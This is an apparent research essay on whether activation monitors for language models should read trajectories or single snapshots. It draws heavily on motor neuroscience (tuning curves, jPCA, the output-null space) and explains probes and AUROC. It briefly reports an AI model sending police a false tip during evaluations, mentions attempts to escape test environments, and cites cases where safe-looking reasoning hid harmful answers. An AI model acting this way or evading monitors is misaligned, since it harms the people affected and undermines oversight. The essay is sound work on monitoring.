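# Should safety monitors read trajectories rather than snapshots of model activations?

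## What the two kinds of monitor read

Activation monitoring checks a language model for unsafe behaviour by reading the numbers it computes internally, alongside or instead of the text it produces. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation. A small classifier called a probe can learn to detect a property from that vector, such as whether a harmful answer is coming. A snapshot monitor reads the activation at one token position, usually the last. A trajectory monitor uses, or is intended to use, the way activations or probe scores change along a sequence. A pooled monitor falls between the two. It combines readings from many positions, for example by taking their mean or maximum, and ignores their order. Some developers already run pooled monitors in deployed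 systems.

One reason to monitor a model's activations is that its text can mislead. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that reasoning. But *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of seven such models with their final answers and found that the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful in 3 to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset.

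The other reason is timing, since nobody can recall a form once a model has sent it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for a different problem, attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call, the command through which a model acts on outside software, runs. A monitor of activations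 would have to work in the same short interval, after the model has begun to compute the action and before the command goes out.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how they process text. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, another matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the new token.

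Both parts of a block add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as two steps. With h(ℓ) for the vectors after layer ℓ, and leaving out a rescaling operation,

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The vector at any layer is the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it.

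The result is a grid of vectors with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide, so a single token produces about 87,000 numbers and a thousand-token answer produces about 87 million. A monitor has to reduce these to one score, and snapshot, pooled and trajectory monitors differ in what information they discard.

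The software keeps a key-value cache so that attention can access earlier tokens. At each attention layer, every token produces a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. A later token produces a query. The layer compares the query with all the stored keys and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links to earlier tokens in Meta's Llama 3 70B for the prediction made at token 101 alone, since each of the 80 layers has 8 heads (units that do this matching in parallel) and each head reaches back to 100 earlier positions.

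Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the cache holds no information that a monitor of the residual stream would miss. Keys and values are fixed projections of the residual vectors, so the cache only saves time. When the team deleted it and recomputed everything, six models from four families produced exactly the same tokens as before.

Their proof also implies that, at any given layer, the probabilities for the next token depend on the residual vectors at *all* positions so far. The vector at the last position includes whatever attention has copied there up to that layer. A detail from token 40 may already be in it, or may still be only at position 40, where attention can retrieve it at a higher layer or for a later token. So a snapshot monitor reads only part of the state from which the model continues. That part could be an excellent summary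 of the whole, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

### Probes and how to score them

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation and a constant, and it computes

s = w · h + b, then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where h is the activation, w the weights and b the constant. The dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the second formula squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1. For an activation of just two numbers, h = (1, 0.5), with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the score is about 0.73. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from examples with known labels and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as well as they can.

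Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. This works to the extent that the model encodes the property as a direction, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, because linear probes succeed across many models and concepts, but there are well-documented representations that no single direction captures. Some monitors therefore use slightly larger probes. The one in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* passes the activations of several layers through small non-linear networks and combines the outputs in a final layer.

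A probe's training labels matter as much as its formula. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some of their probes on existing texts, labelled by whether the text itself was harmful, and others on a model's own reasoning, labelled by whether its eventual answer was harmful. The same architecture learned to recognise harmful content from the first set and to forecast harmful behaviour from the second, so a score of 0.9 could mean either one.

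One of two measures that recur in the evidence on monitors is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless cases 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful case has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. A figure well below 50% means that the monitor ranks cases backwards, which can happen when a probe is tested on unfamiliar data. One probe from Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored 30.7% on a different set of harmful prompts from the one it was trained on.

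The AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold for raising an alarm, but using a monitor requires one. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, then matters. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor above catches two of the three harmful cases and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one of the three harmful cases.

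When harmful actions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. In the hard cases where safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful answer, the monitors of Chrabąszcz and colleagues caught roughly 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%. On 100,000 agent actions of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with those rates would catch about 40 harmful actions and flag 4,995 harmless ones. A monitor that blocks actions before they run must either produce false alarms at a similar ratio or use a much stricter threshold, so a higher AUROC does not necessarily mean better detection at the false-positive rate it needs.

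### What counts as a trajectory

Researchers use the word "trajectory" for several different objects, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

*Probe scores over tokens.* The monitor applies a probe at every token and gets a curve with one score per token. Raw curves are jumpy. Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who study these curves, found that single-token scores changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they smoothed the curve by having each point summarise all the tokens up to it. The curve takes little storage and is easy to plot, but it can only show movement along directions the probe has already learned.

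A monitor of *raw activations over tokens* reads the path that the whole activation vector at one layer takes as the text proceeds. In 1991, before transformers, Jeffrey Elman reduced the hidden states of a small recurrent network to a few dimensions and followed their path through successive words of a sentence, as Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field. The path may reveal movement that no existing probe measures. But each step has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can easily find patterns that hold only in its training data.

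*Activations over layers.* A monitor can also follow a single token's vector from layer to layer. The sequence then has one step per layer, 34 in Gemma 3 4B, however long the text is. Every step is at the same point in the text, so the path describes how the network processes that one token. A monitor that reads every layer at the last token therefore reads a trajectory through the layers, even though it is a snapshot with respect to the text.

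An agent is a model that works on a task in rounds, each of which might include reasoning, a tool call and the tool's reply. A monitor can average the activations or scores within each round and track those averages from round to round. This keeps the order of the rounds but discards the order of tokens within them. It works well for detecting slow changes over a long task, but poorly for detecting a change that happens a few tokens before a tool call.

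Usage is sometimes looser. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) includes among its detection methods tracking how hidden representations change during deceptive as against non-deceptive behaviour. That could describe either a curve over tokens or a comparison between separate runs that ignores sequence.

### The shuffle test

Take three runs of five tokens each, with these probe scores:

| Run | Scores | Last | Mean | Maximum | Slope per token |
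|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.9 | +0.16 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.9 | −0.16 |

A snapshot monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags B and passes A and C. A pooled monitor that takes the maximum flags all three. Neither distinguishes A from C, and because the runs contain the same five numbers, no other statistic that ignores order, such as the median or variance, can either. Distinguishing them requires a readout that depends on order, such as the slope or the position of the peak. Whether the difference between A and C matters is an empirical question. C might be a run in which the prompt contained something alarming but nothing came of it, and A one in which the alarming reading arose midway. Alternatively, the timing of the peak might be noise.

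Shuffling the positions tests whether a monitor described as using a trajectory actually does. If shuffling never changes the monitor's output, it is a pooled monitor.

The test shuffles the readings after the model has computed them, not the tokens that go into the model. A transformer is highly sensitive to word order, so each activation already reflects the order of the text before it, and an order-free monitor can benefit from that. A shuffle can change a snapshot monitor's answer, but only by putting a different reading last. Testing whether the path to the last reading matters therefore requires keeping that reading in place and shuffling the rest, which is how A and C differ.

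Smoothing is the least obvious trap, because it can change whether a feature depends on the order of the scores. The shuffle therefore has to come before the smoothing. Suppose a monitor replaces each score with the highest score so far. Run A becomes 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, while C becomes 0.9 throughout. The last point of the new curve is the overall maximum, 0.9 in every run and in any order, although it appears to describe where the trajectory ended. The mean, which doesn't normally depend on order, now does, and is 0.58 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.9 for C. Chrabąszcz and colleagues build their curves with a running maximum of this kind, taken over the internal dimensions of the probe before it produces a score, so the same caution applies to features of those curves.

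A single changed answer from a trained classifier proves little, because the change may be in the wrong direction as often as the right one. It is more informative to compare the AUROC of a classifier trained on ordered sequences with that of one trained on shuffled sequences. Retraining is necessary, since a classifier trained only on ordered sequences may do badly on shuffled ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

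### Spikes, firing rates and the population state

Neuroscientists take similar readings from the brain. Neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Counting spikes over a short window gives a firing rate, so 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds is 60 per second. An experimenter with electrodes on 100 neurons has 100 firing rates at each moment and can treat them as the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space, called the population state. The point moves as the rates change, and motor neuroscientists, who once described neurons one at a time, came to study its path. A probe can apply the same formula to a population state as to an activation, but firing rates are measured less precisely. The rates are estimated from a few noisy spikes in a small sample of cells, and experimenters usually average over a time window or many repetitions of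 the same movement to reduce the noise. A developer, by contrast, can read every activation in a transformer exactly and run the same input again.

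## How motor neuroscience moved from tuning curves to trajectories

Motor neuroscientists began by relating the firing of single neurons to one variable, the direction of a reach. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a rhesus monkey to move a handle from a central light to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. While it moved, they recorded cells in the primary motor cortex, a brain area that sends signals to the spinal cord and helps control the arm. According to *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, about 75% of the cells active during these movements changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. Each of these cells fired fastest for one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further a reach was from it.

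A cosine describes the pattern well. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the formula as

f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

where θ is the direction of the reach, θ_PD the preferred direction, b the cell's average rate and k the extra firing at the preferred direction. The graph of f against θ is the cell's tuning curve. It is static, in that a direction goes in, a rate comes out, and time appears nowhere.

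One tuned neuron cannot identify a direction. Take a cell with an average of 20 spikes per second, a k of 10 and a preferred direction of 0°, directly to the right. It fires 25 spikes per second for a reach at 60°, up and to the right, but also for one at −60°, down and to the right. Georgopoulos and colleagues removed the ambiguity by combining cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, as long as the difference between its current rate and its average, and the arrow flips when the rate is below average. The sum of the arrows is the population vector. For a reach at 60°, three cells with the same b and k and evenly spaced preferred directions give:

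| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from average | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 25 | +5 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 120° | 25 | +5 | −2.5 | +4.3 |
| 240° | 10 | −10 | +5.0 | +8.7 |
| Sum | | | +7.5 | +13.0 |

An arrow 7.5 units across and 13 up points at 60°, the direction of the reach. Each of its two coordinates is a weighted sum of firing rates, calculated the same way as w · h in a linear probe. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* describes this method as accurate in every brain area where researchers have used it.

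In a delayed-reach task, the monkey sees the target but must wait for a go cue. During the wait, many motor cortex cells already fire differently for different targets, which is called preparatory activity. Lebedev (2017) recalls in *Cortical activity in the null space* that Georgopoulos's group found that the population vector also pointed in the direction of the coming reach during the delay. So a static readout could decode an upcoming movement.

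### What tuning curves left unexplained

Tuning curves did less well at explaining why individual cells fired as they did. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) recorded an average of 810 trials per neuron, enough to see fine detail in the averaged firing rates. Most cells' rates rose and fell in several phases within a single reach, rather than simply being higher for one direction and lower for others, and the pattern differed from cell to cell.

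A cell's preferred direction can also change between preparation and movement. A cell that fires most while the monkey prepares a leftward reach may fire most during a rightward one. Churchland and colleagues found that the correlation between a cell's tuning in the two periods was, on average, nearly zero. Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) found a moderate correlation of 0.4 between preferred directions in the two periods (*Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*). Even at 0.4, a cell's preferred direction during preparation is a poor predictor of its preferred direction during movement.

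The shifts were evidence against the idea that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity and triggers the movement when it crosses a threshold. Under that idea, only the strength of the activity should change between preparation and movement, not the tuning. Higher firing during the delay should also bring faster reactions, but Kaufman, Churchland and Shenoy (2013), in *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution*, point to earlier experiments in which it did not.

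Defenders of tuning could add more variables. Churchland and colleagues write the general version as

rₙ(t) = fₙ(param₁(t), param₂(t), param₃(t), …)

where rₙ(t) is the rate of neuron n at time t and the parameters might include hand velocity, target position or muscle force. With enough of them, almost any sequence of rises and falls can be fitted, and researchers disagreed markedly about which parameters belonged on the list. Time does enter this equation, but only because the parameters change. Nothing in it connects the population's state at one moment with its state at the next.

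### The population as a dynamical system

The alternative makes that connection the central assumption:

dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t)

Here r(t) is the population state, dr/dt is its rate of change, and u(t) is the input from elsewhere in the nervous system. The function f describes how the population's present activity affects what it does next. A pendulum's motion also depends on its present state, which includes both position and velocity, because at its lowest point it may be swinging left or right. A plot of velocity against position traces a loop as the pendulum swings.

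On this account, inputs during the preparatory delay bring the population to a starting state suited to the coming reach. After the go cue, the population's dynamics drive its activity, and different starting states lead along different paths to different patterns of muscle activity.

A rotation of the population state, for example, could scramble a neuron's tuning. Suppose the state has two coordinates, and that preparing to reach left puts it at (1, 0) while preparing to reach right puts it at (−1, 0). If both states then rotate by half a turn, the leftward state ends at (−1, 0) and the rightward one at (1, 0). A neuron whose rate follows the first coordinate fires more for left during preparation and more for right during movement. Its preferred direction reverses, although the state rotates in the same way for both reaches.

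If f in the equation stays the same and the inputs are predictable, the state at one moment determines the rest of the path. Churchland and colleagues report that the preparatory state made the subsequent states reasonably predictable. So the fact that a system is dynamical doesn't rule out reading it at a single moment, provided that the reading captures enough of the state.

It is less clear how predictable the inputs are. Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues built a network model of the motor cortex and found that several combinations of external input and internal connections reproduced their recordings. They chose the one with the least external input, based on an assumption about economy rather than on the recordings alone. In that solution, inputs shape the activity during preparation, and strong internal connections dominate during movement.

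### Looking for rotations with jPCA

Churchland and colleagues looked for rotational dynamics because rhythmic activity drives movements across the animal kingdom. They first checked a swimming leech and a walking monkey, where they expected rotation, and found that the population state rotated in time with the movement. They then asked whether it would also rotate during a reach, which has no rhythm.

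Their method, jPCA, starts from the average firing rates for each type of reach. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* sets out the steps. The analyst aligns the rates to the start of the movement and normalises each neuron. Principal component analysis then reduces the data to the few directions along which they vary most, usually six. Subtracting each state x from the next one in time gives an estimate of its rate of change. A regression then finds the matrix M that best predicts the rate of change from the state:

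dx/dt = M x

An unrestricted M can describe growth, decay, rotation or a mixture. jPCA also fits a restricted version, M_skew, which has to be skew-symmetric. That means that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and the diagonal itself is zero. In two dimensions this leaves a single free number, ω:

dx₁/dt = −ω x₂

dx₂/dt = ω x₁

With ω = 10 per second, a state at (1, 0) has a rate of change of (0, 10), so it moves up. At (0, 1) its rate of change is (−10, 0), so it moves left. The motion is always at right angles to the line from the origin, so the path is a circle, and each turn takes 0.63 seconds. In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix describes up to three such rotations in separate planes, and jPCA finds the plane with the fastest rotation. Comparing the fits of M_skew and M shows how much of the linear dynamics is rotation.

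The team applied this to nine datasets from four monkeys, each with between 27 and 108 types of reach, and plotted the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity. The state rotated in every dataset. For each monkey, the direction of rotation was the same across all reaches, including those in opposite directions and, in two animals, those that curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The preparatory state set the size of the rotation and its starting angle. The jPCA plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes with different frequencies together captured 50 to 70%, so the rotations were a large part of the recorded activity. M_skew also fitted nearly as well as the unrestricted matrix.

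Churchland and colleagues tested whether tuning could produce the same rotations by simulating one population of neurons tuned to hand velocity and another tuned to a mix of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. They matched the simulations to the real recordings in firing rates, numbers of cells and noise. Neither population's activity rotated consistently, though the second had responses with several phases. The recorded muscle activity did not rotate consistently either. Yet they could reconstruct the activity of a shoulder muscle almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, by adding a fast and a slow rotation whose sizes and starting angles differed between reaches. Rotating neural activity is therefore a plausible way to produce a movement that isn't rhythmic.

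Reach speed gave a sharper test, since most tuning accounts imply that neural activity should unfold faster during a faster reach. In two monkeys instructed to reach either fast or slowly, the rotation took about as long at both speeds but was larger for fast reaches. Researchers have since applied jPCA to many other brain areas and tasks, catalogued in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*. They still dispute how much of the rotation reflects dynamics of this kind.

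A later test did not depend on rotation at all. Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles*, arranged recordings in a block of numbers with neurons along one side, types of reach or stimulus along another, and time along the third. They compared two idealised sources of such data:

x(c, t) = B u(c, t)

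x(c, t+1) = A x(c, t)

In the first equation, the population state x for condition c is a readout of outside variables u. If there are ten such variables, each neuron's activity is a mixture of ten basic patterns, however many neurons there are. In the second equation, the population follows its own rule A from a starting state. The limit then applies to conditions rather than neurons, so the response in each condition is a mixture of a few basic responses of the whole population.

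Seely and colleagues therefore rebuilt each dataset twice, once from a fixed number of basic neurons and once from the same number of basic conditions. The basic neurons gave the better reconstruction in all three datasets from the visual cortex, which responds to outside images, while the basic conditions did so in all four from the motor cortex. Simulated populations matched the motor cortex only when they had strong internal dynamics. This is better evidence for the dynamical view than a picture of looping trajectories, but it compares classes of model and cannot show that every motor neuron fits the same class. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, allow for a mixture in which some cells represent movement variables and others serve internal computation.

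### Preparing without moving

If motor cortex cells drive the muscles, something must explain why their firing during the delay before the go cue doesn't move the arm. One possibility is that a group of inhibitory cells acts as a gate, holding back the output until the cue. Kaufman, Churchland and Shenoy looked for such cells among 170 neurons in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys. Gate cells should be active during preparation and go quiet during movement. Few neurons clearly did this, and the 52 that were probably inhibitory, judging by their brief spikes, tended to fire more during movement. The group had also failed to find a gate in earlier work on the neighbouring premotor cortex.

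In 2014 the same three scientists and Stephen Ryu proposed that no gate is necessary, because preparatory activity cancels out on its way to the muscles. To see how, suppose two neurons each fire at 10 spikes per second at rest, and a muscle contracts when the sum of their rates exceeds 20.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach left | 15 | 5 | 20 | +10 |
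| Preparing to reach right | 5 | 15 | 20 | −10 |
| Moving | 18 | 14 | 32 | +4 |

During preparation, the rates change by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum, which drives the muscle, stays at its resting level. An observer can still tell which reach is coming by measuring the difference between the rates. Changes that preserve the sum lie in the output-null space, and changes that alter it are output-potent. With hundreds of neurons and a few dozen muscles, the output-null space has many dimensions, so preparatory activity can vary in many ways without affecting the muscles.

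To test the idea, the 2014 team used regression to find weights that predicted muscle activity from neural activity during movement. They then applied the same weights to neural activity during the delay. The predicted muscle activity was close to zero, although the neurons were active and their firing depended on the target. The team found a similar relationship between the premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex.

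"Null" describes only the immediate effect of a preparatory state. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) distinguishes this from the state's later effect, once the dynamics have run. A good starting state has no immediate effect on the muscles but a large later one. In the paper's model, 200 neurons controlled a two-jointed arm, and only about eight directions in the population state had much influence on the movement, so the same reach could begin from many different states.

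One of Lebedev's two objections to the 2014 result is that it conflicts with the population vector, which is also a weighted sum of firing rates but did point at the target during the delay. The conflict is only partial, because Georgopoulos's group decoded direction and never tried to predict muscle activity. Lebedev suggests that gaze could explain the difference. The monkeys in the 2014 study had to look at the centre of the screen during the delay and could look at the target afterwards, whereas Georgopoulos's monkeys could look anywhere throughout. Gaze and attention both affect the firing of these cells, so the apparent null space might reflect a change in where the monkey looked and attended, or the old population vector might partly have tracked gaze. Keeping the monkey's gaze fixed for the whole trial would help to decide between these explanations.

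His other objection is that regression weights capture a correlation between neurons and muscles, which could arise from a shared input, and need not match the physical connections. Decoders trained on one task often fail on another, such as a switch from forward to backward walking. A near-zero output during the delay might therefore show only that the decoder was being used outside the conditions it was trained in. Lebedev grants that this would not explain why activity in the null space was so strong. Under either interpretation, a probe whose weights were learned at the moment of action can output zero during preparation, even when different weights would reveal the upcoming action.

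Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, found a brain area where the null-space account fails. They studied the part of the frontal eye fields that controls smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object. Cells there increase their firing while the monkey looks at a stationary spot and waits for it to move. Cells with larger increases during the wait tended to have larger increases during pursuit, with correlations of 0.17 in one monkey and 0.55 in the other. A readout fitted to the movement would wrongly predict during the wait that the eyes were already moving.

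Darlington and Lisberger propose that this area sets a gain, or volume control, on visual motion. In simplified form,

eye movement = gain × visual motion

so while the target is still, the product is zero however high the gain. To measure the gain, they moved the target for 50 milliseconds at different points during the wait. The eyes responded more strongly to the same small motion as the wait went on, in parallel with the rise in firing. When the monkeys had reason to expect fast targets, the average response was 3.02 degrees per second, against 2.27 when they expected slow ones. The parallels are close, but the measurements of eye movements and of neurons came from separate sessions, and the experiment did not alter the neurons' firing to see whether the gain would follow. Rapid eye jumps have yet another safeguard, a set of brainstem cells that really does work as a gate. The output-null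 space is thus one solution among several, and finding preparation in a system does not reveal which one it uses.

### Timing, lead and learning

All this evidence about reaching came from animals that had to wait, so preparatory activity may have been a product of the wait, for example a way of holding back the arm. In *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had two monkeys make the same reaches in three situations. In the first, the monkeys waited for a go cue. In the second, they could reach whenever they liked but earned more juice by holding off for up to 1.2 seconds. In the third, the target shot towards the edge of the screen as soon as it appeared, and the monkeys had to catch it. These last reaches were close to automatic and began about 200 milliseconds after the target appeared, a reaction time roughly 45 milliseconds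 shorter than after a go cue.

The team used the delay before the go cue to identify the dimensions that preparatory activity occupies, then measured activity in those dimensions in the other situations. The same sequence of events appeared each time, and the preparatory state for a given direction was similar. When the monkeys chose when to move, preparatory activity grew until the movement began. Activity that restrained the arm should have faded as the reach approached, so this result favours the view that the activity prepares the reach.

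In the near-automatic reaches, however, the preparatory events came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement-related ones. Lara and colleagues conclude that preparation need not involve slow, high-level planning and probably just initialises the circuits that produce the movement. Preparation may start long before movement in the laboratory because the task imposes a long wait, so even if it reliably precedes every action, it may not leave time to intervene.

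The preparatory state can also change without any lasting change in behaviour. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories* (Sun, O’Shea and colleagues, 2022), two monkeys reached for targets while a robotic handle pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed. They learned to push back by practising with one target. Along the dimensions that predicted the force of the coming reach, preparatory activity changed for that target and its neighbours, matching the change in behaviour. Along a dimension at right angles to these, activity shifted by the same amount for all 12 targets, including those for which the reach had not changed.

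Sun and colleagues then switched the sideways force off. Over hundreds of trials the reaches returned to normal, and so did the activity in the force-predicting dimensions, but the uniform shift remained. A decoder could tell from a single trial whether a preparatory state came from before learning or afterwards. The shift may store a memory of the learned force, since the monkeys learned it faster the second time. An alarm that responded to any departure from the usual preparatory state would have kept sounding after the behaviour returned to normal.

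Even the largest change in population activity carries little information about which movement is coming. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016), in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, separated activity that differed between reaches from activity common to all of them. Two monkeys made straight and curved reaches of many lengths and speeds, with 27 types in most datasets and 108 in one. The largest component was nearly identical for every reach. It changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the timing of that change predicted most of the trial-to-trial variation in reaction time. The components that identified the reach were smaller and lay in almost perpendicular dimensions. A method that tracks only the largest change in population activity would therefore predict when a reach starts but could barely distinguish a left reach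 from a right one.

### Two changes that came together

The 2024 review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space*, in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, describes the field's shift from single-neuron tuning to "population-level factors and their dynamics". This shift combines two logically independent changes, since a researcher can study many neurons at one moment or one neuron over time.

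| | At one moment | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Tuning curve | Firing rate with several phases in one reach |
| Many neurons | Population vector, output-null space | Dynamical system, jPCA |

Several of the most striking results required looking at many neurons together, but not tracking how their activity changed within a trial. The output-null space depends only on how firing rates add up at a single moment, as the two-neuron example shows. Sun and colleagues found their uniform shift by comparing preparatory states from different stages of learning, and the choice of time window within the preparatory period made little difference. The rotations and the test by Seely and colleagues did require several time points. With only one, the block of numbers in the Seely test becomes an ordinary table, which can always be rebuilt equally well from either side, so the comparison is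 uninformative.

A linear probe on a language model belongs in the bottom left of the table. It weighs all the numbers in an activation together, so it can use differences and cancellations that no single number reveals. Its counterpart in neuroscience is the population vector, so the failures of single-neuron tuning curves are not evidence against linear probes. A trajectory monitor differs only in reading many moments instead of one. The motor cortex studies support that change mainly as a way to explain how the brain generates a reach. To support it for detection, a study has to show that the path predicts the coming action better than a good reading of the whole population at one well-chosen moment. Neither Churchland and colleagues nor Seely and colleagues made that comparison.

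## Decoding a monkey's choice before it moves

A monkey that is free to choose between two targets can change its mind before it moves. Averaging over many trials hides these changes because they happen at different times. Finding them requires reading brain activity at every moment of a single trial. Kaufman and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, did this with a linear decoder whose weights never changed.

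Two monkeys, J and N, played a maze game. Each trial showed two targets with barriers around them, and the monkey had to wait up to a second for a go cue before reaching for one. A barrier blocked one target on forced-choice trials, while on free-choice trials both targets were open and earned the same reward. On about 58% of trials, a barrier changed length at a random moment, which could block a target, open one, or make one easier or harder to reach.

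Electrodes in the premotor and primary motor cortex recorded 96 to 196 units at once, where a unit is one neuron or a few whose signals can't be separated. The team trained the decoder only on forced choices. Its output was a weighted sum of smoothed spike counts, whose sign indicated left or right. They then applied the same weights every 20 milliseconds, from before the maze appeared until 200 milliseconds before the hand moved. Separate weights for each moment would have made decoding easier, but then a swing in the output could have come from a change in the weights rather than a change in brain activity.

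At the last reading, the decoder was right on 99% of J's forced trials and 94% of N's. On free choices, which were not in its training data, it was right on 96% for J and 88% for N in the datasets with at least 1,000 trials, and on 80% in two smaller datasets from N. Retraining on free choices didn't help. Of 104 clearly tuned units, 102 preferred the same target in both kinds of trial, so a free choice seems to use much the same neural code as a forced one. Researchers who train a probe on a language model's instructed behaviour can't assume that the same is true of the model's free choices. These figures come only from sessions in which decoding worked. One of N's recordings could not be decoded at all, and three others yielded results for only one of the two maze layouts.

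This decoder is the equivalent of a snapshot probe run at every token, except that each reading summarised a short stretch of activity, because the smoothing drew on neighbouring moments.

### Reversals during the wait

Kaufman and colleagues counted a change of mind only if the reading at one moment was at least ten times as likely to come from a leftward forced trial as from a rightward one, and the reading at another moment was at least ten times as likely to come from a rightward forced trial as from a leftward one.

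| Trial | Share with a reversal |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, no barrier change | 2% |
| Free choice, no barrier change | 13% |
| Blocked target opens, monkey keeps to the other | 5% |
| Blocked target opens, monkey takes it | 40% |
| Hard target becomes easy, monkey takes the one that was always easy | 12% |
| Hard target becomes easy, monkey takes it | 41% |

Reversals were most common in trials where the monkey had the most reason to change its plan. The 13% is striking because nothing on the screen had changed in those trials, though the rate ranged from 3% to 24% between datasets. The decoder also seems to have missed many changes of plan. A monkey that took a newly opened target had presumably been planning to reach the other one, yet only 40% of these trials showed a reversal. In the others, the monkey probably switched in the final 200 milliseconds, which the team did not decode, or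 during the reach.

Detecting a reversal requires many readings but almost no information about their order. Apart from an adjustment for what is typical at each time, the rule is only that a trial must contain both a strongly left and a strongly right reading, so shuffling the readings would not change the result. Order is needed to tell which target the monkey favoured first, though the last reading is usually enough to work that out. The last reading is also the best one for predicting the reach, because an average over the whole wait would mix the abandoned plan with the one the monkey is about to carry out.

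An apparent reversal could still be decoder noise, so the team checked the mid-trial readings in three ways. The first used trials with short delays. The monkeys could not know how long a delay would last, so these trials could test the accuracy of early readings. Accuracy levelled off 200 to 250 milliseconds after the maze appeared, so readings from then on were about equally reliable.

The second check used trials in which a barrier blocked one of two open targets during the wait. Because the blocked target was picked at random, the monkey should already have been planning to reach for it about half the time, and the decoded choice switched to the other target after the change on about half of the trials. The last reading was correct on 91% of these trials for monkey J and 94% for monkey N.

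The third check used reaction times. When a target closed around the time of the go cue, a monkey that had planned to reach for it had to make a new plan. On trials where the decoder indicated that the monkey had planned to reach for the closed target, monkey J's median reaction time was 68 milliseconds longer. Monkey N's was 24 milliseconds longer, which was not statistically significant, so only monkey J's data support this check.

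The team also examined the population state during reversals, using the 12 dimensions to which they had reduced the recordings. When the decoder's output passed through zero, the state did not come near its position before the maze appeared, which suggests that the monkey had not gone back to having no plan. The same decoder score can therefore correspond to two quite different internal states.

### Hesitation without a trace

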